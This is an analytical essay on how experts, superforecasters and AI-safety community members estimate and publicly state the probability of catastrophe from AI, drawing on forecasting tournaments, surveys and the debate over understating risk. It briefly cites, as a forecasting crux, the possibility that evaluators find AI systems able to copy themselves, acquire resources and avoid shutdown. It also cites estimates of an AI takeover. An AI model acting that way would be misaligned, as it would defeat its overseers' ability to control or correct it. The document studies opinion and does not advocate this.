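The Forecasting Research Institute had already given two groups much longer to learn each other's arguments. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. By Rose Hadshar's count, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier contests about events a year or two away, such as elections. The experts specialised in different dangers, and only about 30 counted as experts on AI.

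The two groups also had different social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first gave forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the institute merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to estimate future biological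 risks, notes that people still submitted individual forecasts after the merger, so nobody had to adopt a team's number.

The institute paid for persuasion. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters could not be paid for accuracy on questions about extinction, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the tournament, participants gave their own forecast for each long-run question and also predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. The closest predictions earned higher scores.

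Paying people to predict others' forecasts accurately need not push them to conform. Suppose a participant privately puts the probability of extinction from AI at 15%, and expects the typical expert to say 4% and the typical superforecaster 0.5%. She can state all three numbers honestly. If the real medians are 3% and 0.4%, she scores well even though her own forecast is far from both. If the scheme instead rewarded people for keeping their own forecasts close to the group's, she would earn more by understating hers.

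The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about AI. Hadshar reports that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' views are also better at predicting the future, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests that this may be because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

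Another explanation is that many people assume others think roughly as they do. In a tournament where most forecasts are low, someone with a low estimate who makes this assumption will predict other people's forecasts well without any special insight, while someone who estimates 20% will predict them badly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who argued strongly that AI was dangerous overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of the risk, which is consistent with this explanation. This mistake could also matter outside a tournament, because a worried researcher who wrongly thinks colleagues are equally worried will feel less need to tone down an estimate, and may make colleagues with lower estimates feel out of place.

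### What four months of debate changed

The interview with Karger gives the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 before and after the debate.

| Group | Private forecast at the start (%) | Forecast at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| AI experts | 6 | 3 |

The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times as high, down from 12 times.

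If everyone had moved halfway towards the general average, with the two groups weighted equally and differences measured as ratios, the superforecasters would have risen to about 0.9% and the experts would have fallen to about 3.3%. The experts' median did end up near 3.3%, but the superforecasters' median fell, away from the experts, and simple conformity across the groups can't explain that fall.

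Even the fall in the experts' median estimate may have had little to do with the superforecasters. Karger mentions news at the time about growing attention to AI safety as another possible cause, and warns against relying on the result's statistical significance. A commenter on the institute's announcement says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

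The tournament is a better test of deference than of reputational pressure. One participant remembered teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and never developed any connection with them. Disagreeing with teammates like these carries very little risk, even if they can vote on a small prize. The results show that the two groups did not take each other's views as strong evidence, but not what the same people would have said to colleagues who knew their names.

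### Conformity within a group

If experts shift their stated estimates halfway toward their own group's average, that average may not change. Conformity within each group could therefore leave the gap between the groups unchanged, and two groups can disagree for years while the members of each feel strong pressure to agree with the rest of their group.

The gap already existed in the first private forecasts, so any conformity that contributed to it came before the tournament. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster who replied that Ord was "one random philosopher". Ord's estimate had almost no influence on people who didn't already trust him.

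The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' median was so close to these forecasts that a reader wondered whether they had anchored on them. The superforecasters had the same list, but their estimate was about a tenth of the experts'. A list like this influences people who think the forecasters on it know the subject.

One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar estimate because they would look even crazier. The material had presented those two estimates as the pessimists' position. If this is right, even anonymous forecasters may avoid giving the most extreme estimate in their group. But it is a guess about other people's motives, and someone who stopped at 10% might have found Ord convincing.

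Selection could explain the persistent gap equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risks, which suggests that people bring a general outlook to the subject. One commenter suggested that an academic who agrees to spend months discussing the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to odd ideas, whereas superforecasters do this sort of thing as a hobby.

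The two groups gave nearly identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes. The geological record supplies a base rate for these risks, so nobody has to decide whom to trust. The groups disagreed about AI, which has no such record. Karger and colleagues suggest that people feel freer to look for evidence that confirms what they already think when a wrong forecast is less likely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

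Karger points out in the interview that this pattern also has an innocent explanation. The beginning of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who sincerely expect very different futures may agree about the next two years.

### Eighty hours on one question

The tournament spread people's attention over 59 questions. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a project on AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes its participants as eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

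The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their numbers changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Because the institute chose people for their extreme views, their estimates would probably have moved somewhat back towards the middle anyway.

These sceptics are a problem for Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity explains scepticism. They spent 80 hours on the arguments, and the institute found that each side could summarise the other's case well. One reader of the report disagreed, because the sceptics' summary left out the claim that opened the concerned group's own account, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Perhaps the sceptics had missed the central point. But if 80 hours is too little to grasp it, a short course on terminology won't persuade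 many NeurIPS authors.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. On average, the institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups.

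Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%, counting large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The longer deadline and broader definition brought the two groups within ten points of each other, from estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

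Both groups named their peers' opinions as a crux, which is the finding most relevant to social influence. They could learn a great deal about their own future beliefs from whether their peers became more or less worried over time. We would expect this answer from people who defer to their peers, but also from people who plan to follow the evidence and think their peers will too. Reputational pressure is a less natural reading, because participants were describing what would change their beliefs, not what they would say in public.

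One commenter thought safety researchers had more reason than superforecasters to keep their estimates, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This seems to understate the superforecasters' reasons. They have a reputation for not falling for hype, and one who took part in the tournament found that many others saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before.

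### Scoring the short-run forecasts

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

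The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as green hydrogen and nuclear weapons. People's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk. If one group's p(doom) came from a better understanding of the world, we might expect that to show up in its short-run accuracy. Neither group's record so far is a reason for the other to defer to it, although the superforecasters have more reason to revise their views about AI.

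### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers given in May and June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters are therefore at least as worried as the experts about AI harms of a more familiar size.

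The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Two colleagues' p(doom) estimates can differ fivefold because they expect different paces of progress, even if they agree about what would follow from each pace.

Questions that ask experts to predict their peers' answers can easily cause confusion. The institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that it had misreported one such question put to the panel. A reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell whether it represents what people think or what they expect others to say.

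AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, slightly above the 2026 panel's estimate even for a scenario of rapid progress. A likely reason for the difference is that the institute asked different people, since many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. It would be surprising if four years of faster-than-expected progress had made experts less worried.

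## What safety leaders estimate and what members think their peers believe

Shortly before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risks, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They collected the answers in February and published 59 of them without names. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023.

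The question doesn't mention AI, so not every answer is a p(doom). One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and said most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive, which excludes a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of them. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and not necessarily bad. In a comment on the results, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Multiplying the two gives about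 a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period, so the answer depends heavily on whether a takeover without extinction counts.

### Whether the spread rules out conformity

The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people (15%) said 70% or more.

A group under strong pressure to agree would not normally look like this. Suppose that everyone had stated the average of their private estimate and the group's mean of 34%, as in the halfway rule. Someone who said 14% would then have a private estimate of

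2 × 14 − 34 = −6%

which is impossible. The rule fails for everyone who said less than 17% or more than 67%, or about two respondents in five.

People could have moved halfway towards the group's centre if they adjusted the odds instead of the percentage. If the centre is 25% (odds of 1 to 3), the private odds of someone who did this are three times the square of their stated odds. The middle half of the group, whose stated estimates ran from 14% to 50%, would then privately range from about 7% to 75%. That is possible, but it would mean that a group invited to discuss a shared concern was even more divided than it appeared. A weaker pull, or one that affected only some people, seems more likely.

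Some of the spread also comes from different readings of "disempowerment". Disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive explains little of it. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

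One commenter thought the survey understated how much people disagree about extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the lowest 5% of forecasts for extinction from AI were below one in a million. People with estimates like that have little reason to attend a summit on existential risk, so selection is enough to explain why no answer was below 5%. But a guest who privately thought 1% might also have rounded up, and we can't tell from the published answers whether anyone did.

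### Kulveit's criticism

Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, then told them to read memos by some of its most central figures. He also objected that the organisers presented the guests' poll answers as the views of "leaders and key thinkers" in the field. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

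Kulveit's example was about which risks to prioritize. Several widely read memos by high-status people had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a small group uses AI to seize permanent power. In the survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the community to put more resources into that problem, the clearest agreement on any risk they rated. Kulveit did not say that any memo had recommended a probability of catastrophe, so his point about invitations applies to the 25% median much more directly than his point about memos does.

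The organiser who replied accepted that the guests were selected for agreement, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, and that some had read the memos before answering. But the organiser thought many had probably answered before reading them and before the full agenda came out, though he or she did not have complete data. The organisers recommended certain memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its users did well, and some that the organisers had recommended received fewer votes. The survey was also partly a response to disagreements the organiser had already heard about, so many guests would have had opinions beforehand.

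The votes are weaker evidence of independence than the timing is. People may vote for a memo because it persuaded them, because they already agreed with it or because someone they admire wrote it. The organisers could learn more by comparing answers submitted before and after the memos appeared. If the two sets matched, the memos probably had little effect, although the same people might still have been influencing the guests for years.

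Another commenter listed five groups that fit poorly into the cluster Kulveit described: people around MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and research on interactions among many AI systems and human institutions. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter replied that a better test was whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus.

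More guests from MIRI would probably have raised the average p(doom), since its staff gave by far the highest estimates in 2021, while more academics would probably have lowered it. A balanced guest list might therefore have produced a similar mean with a wider spread.

The respondents were also probably not all leaders. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the summit, described in *Summit on Existential Security 2023* how it invited about 160 people to an earlier one. A committee of eight chose some of them, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who were less well known. CEA said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. If it chose guests similarly in 2026, the median reflects the views of a professional network that includes some leaders. Asking people to recommend their contacts can also easily produce a group that thinks alike, even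 if nobody intends it.

### Who agreed to publication

The 59 are only those who let the organisers share their answers, which the organisers acknowledge adds a bias beyond the choice of guests. Someone who thinks catastrophe 80% likely might refuse for fear of looking extreme or embarrassing an employer, which would make the published mean too low. The mean could also be too high, if people who think catastrophe 2% likely refused because they didn't want to look out of place, or if people with high estimates were especially keen to publish them as a warning.

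To see how much this could matter, suppose that another 20 people answered but refused publication. If their mean was 15%, the mean for everyone would be

(59 × 34 + 20 × 15) / 79 ≈ 29%

and if it was 60%, the mean for everyone would be about 41%. Both the 20 refusals and their estimates are invented.

Some refusals may have had nothing to do with p(doom). Respondents also rated which causes deserved more money, and a funder might not want grantees to see those ratings. Still, if the organisers found that people who refused had given very different probabilities from people who agreed, that would suggest some estimates are uncomfortable to publish even anonymously.

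### Own views and predicted views

The organisers asked summit guests only about their own beliefs. To detect pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge one another's beliefs, a survey must also ask people what they think their peers believe. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, asked both questions in two surveys in early 2024. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists took part, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

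Respondents to the survey in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each statement, for example that alignment research is on track to succeed, appeared first as an "I think" statement and later as a claim about what the community as a whole believes.

| Group | Statement or topic | Own views | Predicted views of the community |
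|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | AGI will arrive within five years | Most did not expect it | Most others expect it |
| Alignment researchers | Making AI more capable and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | Leaned fairly strongly towards disagreement | Leaned towards agreement |
| Alignment researchers | Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |
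| Alignment researchers | Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| Effective altruists | AI risk and existential risk are promising causes | Mean of 3.84 out of 5 | Mean of 4.43 out of 5 |
| Effective altruists | Causes aimed at the long-term future should be the movement's main focus | About 25% agreed | More than 40% would agree |

Both groups also overestimated how much their peers valued high intelligence, the effective altruists by a factor of about 2.5. Alignment researchers were much better at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. This may be because researchers work on what they find promising, but can go years without mentioning when they expect AGI.

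None of the reported items measured respondents' probability of catastrophe. The closest was about progress before AGI, but someone can expect significant progress and still think disaster is likely. In fact, most of the researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

People who made these mistakes assumed that others disagreed with them, which fits pluralistic ignorance. AE Studio compares the mistakes to the false-consensus effect, but that term usually refers to people assuming that others agree with them, as some worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament seem to have done.

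Some of the gaps could appear even if everyone knew their colleagues' views perfectly. Suppose 60% of researchers mildly agree with a statement and 40% mildly disagree. Every well-informed respondent might then say that the community mildly agrees. Agreement would be 60% when researchers gave their own views and 100% when they predicted the community's view. This could help explain why effective altruists appeared to overestimate their peers' enthusiasm for work on AI risk. It can't explain the answers about AGI within five years, where the predicted view was on the opposite side from the majority's.

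### Whether the respondents resembled the community

Predictions could also miss the survey results simply because the survey reached unusual people. If so, the respondents may have described their community correctly.

In the comments under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher who works on larger surveys of the effective altruism movement reported that highly engaged members gave AI risk more priority than global poverty or animal welfare, as did more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations. AE Studio's respondents had predicted much the same about the community, which suggests that they were right about their peers. AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, not how to divide resources, and that its own sample also consisted of active members. The two sides did not resolve the disagreement, but the larger surveys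 make AE Studio's results weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance among effective altruists.

The sample of alignment researchers has a similar weakness. For *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio invited anyone associated with alignment to fill in an anonymous form and promised to give $40 to a safety organisation for each researcher who did. One respondent, who wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher, had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money and became the most popular choice for the donations. This respondent also found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause or dramatic slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

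AE Studio answered that only 7 of 124 respondents mentioned involvement with the camp, about 80% had funding for their work, and 18% helped lead an organisation. These figures make it unlikely that the respondents were mostly newcomers. But most were under 30, and someone asked about "the community as a whole" may think of its famous members. If famous researchers expected AGI sooner than the respondents did, the predictions describe those researchers fairly well and are wrong only about everyone else.

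Most of the guesses about Bensinger's 2021 results under *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* were too low. This is the only direct evidence on how people misjudge others' p(doom). Researchers who made the same mistake and wanted to fit in would have felt pressure to state a lower p(doom) than they believed. The mistakes about AGI and about progress instead made colleagues seem more alarmed than they were. If researchers misjudged p(doom) in that way, those who wanted to fit in would state a higher one than they believed.

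Both findings could have been accurate at the time. Between the two surveys, Yudkowsky published *Death with Dignity* and famous scientists warned of extinction in open letters, so the most alarmed people may have been more prominent by 2024. This is a guess, and Bensinger's exercise involved only a handful of forecasters and a survey that may have attracted pessimists. Later polls haven't settled the question. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares 14 researchers, who answered privately, with voters on a public forum, but CaML asked neither group for a p(doom) or a prediction of what others would say.

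### Whom people defer to

If people take their impression of the community from a few well-known members, it matters who those members are. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the three sources they deferred to most about when advanced AI will arrive. They could name themselves if they relied on their own judgement.

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast for Open Philanthropy. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

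Deference was more concentrated than a list of five names suggests. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so the three aren't fully independent sources. A commenter on the results added that people who named less popular sources might be relying indirectly on Cotra or Yudkowsky.

Concentration gives one person's change of mind a wide effect. Suppose a quarter of a community gives Cotra's forecast half the weight in their own. If she moves her date eight years earlier, the community's average moves by

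0.25 × 0.5 × 8 = 1 year

before anybody else has looked at new evidence. The survey doesn't show how large the real effect was, because respondents ranked their sources without saying how much weight each received.

It may also understate deference. Many respondents named themselves, and one commenter suggested that this was partly because it is "cool" to have worked out one's own view. Someone replied in agreement, adding that even an anonymous respondent might not want to admit having no independent opinion, and proposed describing the results as whom people "claim" to defer to. Here reputational pressure would lead people to hide an informational cascade. Anyone could answer, so people proud of their own forecasts may also have been more likely to take part.

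This is only indirect evidence about p(doom). People may trust Cotra on how quickly computing power will grow but someone else, or nobody, on whether humans would keep control. The respondents also did not give their own dates, so we can't tell whether those who named the same person had similar forecasts.

The post that launched the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suggests that discussions of p(doom) have the same problem. It recommends stating sources along with the estimate. Someone who says "10%, mostly because Toby Ord thinks so" lets listeners avoid counting Ord's opinion twice.

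## The dispute over understating risk in public, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture, published a post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused people in the safety community of privately wanting AI development to stop while publicly backing only milder measures, for fear of looking extreme. Nate Soares made a similar complaint in 2025, especially about people who work on AI policy in Washington.

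### Leahy and Alfour's charge

A reader of *AI #35* (2023), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, had often heard effective altruists in AI governance defend understating risk in public. These defenders said that the pragmatists supported strong regulation but weren't allowed to say so, and would support it publicly when the time was right. The reader thought this claim was probably wrong or oversold, but added that they might have been talking to the wrong people.

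Leahy and Alfour called such silence lying. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of them, defines lying as communicating information that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This definition includes lying by omission and even by accident. In the follow-up's example, worried people leave a party encouraged by what someone from an AI lab told them, although that person has never said it in public or committed to anything. The speaker may not feel dishonest, because they only stressed different beliefs to different listeners.

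Advocates of candour argue that people's true opinions aren't common knowledge, so each researcher who speaks frankly makes it easier for others to agree that racing to build advanced AI is dangerous, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

*On lies and liars* also calls for people who hide their views to "pay some cost". Critics can't see anyone's private estimate, so they would have to damage people's reputations for sounding calm. Suppose 100 researchers speak mildly about AI, of whom 30 are hiding serious alarm and 70 mean what they say. Critics who punish all 100 will mostly punish honest people, some of whom may start to exaggerate.

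### Soares's case for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people should plainly name the danger that worries them most. He says listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and become suspicious when a proposal is far too small for the danger that supposedly motivates it. He adds that talking about lesser dangers uses up time with officials who might have been ready to discuss the main one.

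His first example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe us out, and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests had toned down their worries for someone who was already very worried, as we would expect under pluralistic ignorance. This is one anecdote from a committed advocate, who says he isn't free to share all the details of such dinners.

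Soares also describes the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his blunt book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. A LessWrong moderator who featured the post found the argument only moderately convincing, because the published endorsements were probably selected for their strength.

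None of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. Of the evidence in the post, this looks the most like reputational pressure, because the same people said different things in private and in public. However, politicians may also be polite to an author they meet, and we can't infer a reader's p(doom) from their praise for a book.

The third example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as Soares describes it, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He found it understandable that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were treating AI regulation as a burden on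 a normal industry, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would not respond by asking for annual reports. He acknowledges that the veto is consistent with both views.

A PauseAI organiser who commented on *A case for courage* offered some support. The organiser had expected people to join for other reasons and start worrying about extinction later, but when PauseAI got its material shared in a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, nobody took it up. Milder topics therefore aren't always an easier way to win people over, although talking about extinction might have worked no better with the same group.

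### Whether omission is dishonest

Mowshowitz agrees in *AI #35* that people keep quiet or downplay the danger far more often than they are too blunt. But he thinks hiding a belief, misleading someone and lying are different, and a person who hides some beliefs can still be trustworthy.

A commenter on *On lies and liars* made the same point by asking its author to list the five political opinions that would cause the most trouble with family or employers, since refusing to answer would be a lie if leaving things out is lying. Another commenter knew confidential information that affected their opinions, so stating an honest conclusion might reveal a secret.

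These examples show that omission can't be the only test. They are a weaker excuse for an adviser who recommends a policy to a legislator but leaves out the belief that matters most to the recommendation. The legislator has asked for the adviser's judgement and will reasonably assume they have received it.

### Keeping access

Advisers who sound like cranks may lose the chance to advise. One commenter on *A case for courage* had co-written a report, mostly in 2023, and met strong resistance behind the scenes to publishing words like "extinction" and even "AGI". They thought pushing too far at that time would have backfired. By 2025 they believed honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted. The SB 1047 drafter similarly cautioned that the success of blunt talk in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

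A critic asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if the bill had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors lobbying against it surely wouldn't have. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted this might be hindsight. They more or less agreed that candour would make the bill less likely to pass, but disagreed about whether the benefit to the public conversation justified it.

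The need for access is therefore a good reason for silence only at some times. The people who keep quiet also decide when to speak, and they may keep putting it off. Even an adviser who judges the moment correctly gives colleagues a false impression of what advisers believe by staying silent until then.

### Numbers too unstable to publish

Some people hesitate to state a probability because they don't trust their own estimate. When Daniel Kokotajlo gave his p(doom) as 70% in 2023, a reader remembered it recently being 85%, which would mean his estimated chance of avoiding doom had doubled. Kokotajlo said he felt much more uncertain about p(doom) than about when advanced AI would arrive. Someone whose estimate changes that much within months may reasonably not want it quoted years later.

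Soares answered that people can be unsure of the number but still confident that the race to superintelligence is reckless, which he considered more important. He suspected that when officials ask how bad things look, some advisers dither between 25% and 90% and forget to say that either figure makes the race reckless. Buck Shlegeris doubted that this happens much. He also warned that treating a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so makes people less comfortable saying why they disagree.

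### People who aren't hiding anything

The accusation is also true only if the people who sound calm are secretly alarmed. Soares wrote in the comments that he didn't think "most anyone" who had studied the issues considered the danger really small. Readers replied that they knew of informed sceptics, including Quintin Pope, whom one of them remembered giving a p(doom) of around 1%.

People can also be alarmed without wanting to say "stop". One commenter argued that, from the perspective of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. They compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime should end. The regime did end, but what followed depended so much on how it ended that the slogan had been a poor guide.

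Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky explained such a position in October 2023. They supported responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to pausing if their safeguards are no longer adequate for their systems' dangerous capabilities. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano says pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world, but he worries that a pause in the West alone could drive development to places with laxer rules and lead to faster growth later. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky says the world would pause now if it were all up to him, and he puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90%. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

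Both men recommended a moderate policy while stating a radical belief, which makes it harder to argue that moderates must keep quiet. But their reasons for moderation are substantial, so we can't assume that other moderates are simply afraid. Social pressure seems to have made Karnofsky more candid. He wrote partly because several people had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause, and he recognised that others might mistake his silence for opposition.

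A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* still worried about "purity-testing", in which a movement makes scientists endorse the most extreme policy because it would work in theory. They compared this to requiring every climate scientist to call for the end of capitalism. Another commenter replied that people can say a pause would solve the problem without campaigning for one, which is roughly what Christiano had done.

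### Four ways to sound less worried

Both sides often use "lying" or "cowardice" for several different behaviours. Suppose a researcher privately puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 40%.

| Behaviour | What the researcher might say | What a listener might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a false number | "About 10%." | The researcher is only moderately worried |
| Refusing to give a number | "I'd rather not put a figure on it." | The researcher has no strong view |
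| Giving the true number in mild words | "Perhaps 40%, but I'm sure we'll manage it." | The situation is under control |
| Choosing a different topic | "AI could help terrorists make bioweapons." | Terrorism is the researcher's main concern |

Strictly, only stating a false number is falsification, but the other behaviours can mislead listeners just as badly. Suppose five researchers privately say 5% and five say 40%, for a mean of 22.5%. If the worried five say 10% in public, the published mean is 7.5%. If they refuse to answer or talk about bioweapons instead, only the 5% estimates are published, and the mean is 5%, which is further from the private mean than if they had lied.

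Mild wording does not change the average stated probability, but it changes how people interpret it. Soares complains that a phrase such as "mitigate extreme risks" lets a speaker treat the risks as tiny one day and large the next. A commenter on Christiano's post cited an open letter that asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next. The commenter thought it more likely than not that AI would do so in all of them, and considered the letter's wording a severe understatement.

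Every behaviour except stating a false number can also be sincere. Many people in Washington, for example, worry about bioweapons for their own sake. Soares suggests asking whether they would still put bioweapons first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. This test is good in principle, but it relies on people knowing their own motives. One respondent to the 2020 survey noticed only afterwards that they had been giving sceptical listeners lower numbers.

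### What executives told different audiences

AI executives' public statements are recorded with dates, so we can compare what the same person told different audiences. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is the most useful example.

| Date | Setting | What Altman said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Personal blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
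| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | The industry could cause significant harm to the world, and a new agency should license the most capable AI |
| 30 May 2023 | Joint public statement | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| November 2023 | Interview | He didn't think we were all going to go extinct |
| September 2024 | Essay | AI would bring good and bad changes to the labour market (he did not mention extinction) |
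| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous |

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's sentence from 2015, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman mentioned significant harm to the world only after that. Two weeks later he signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

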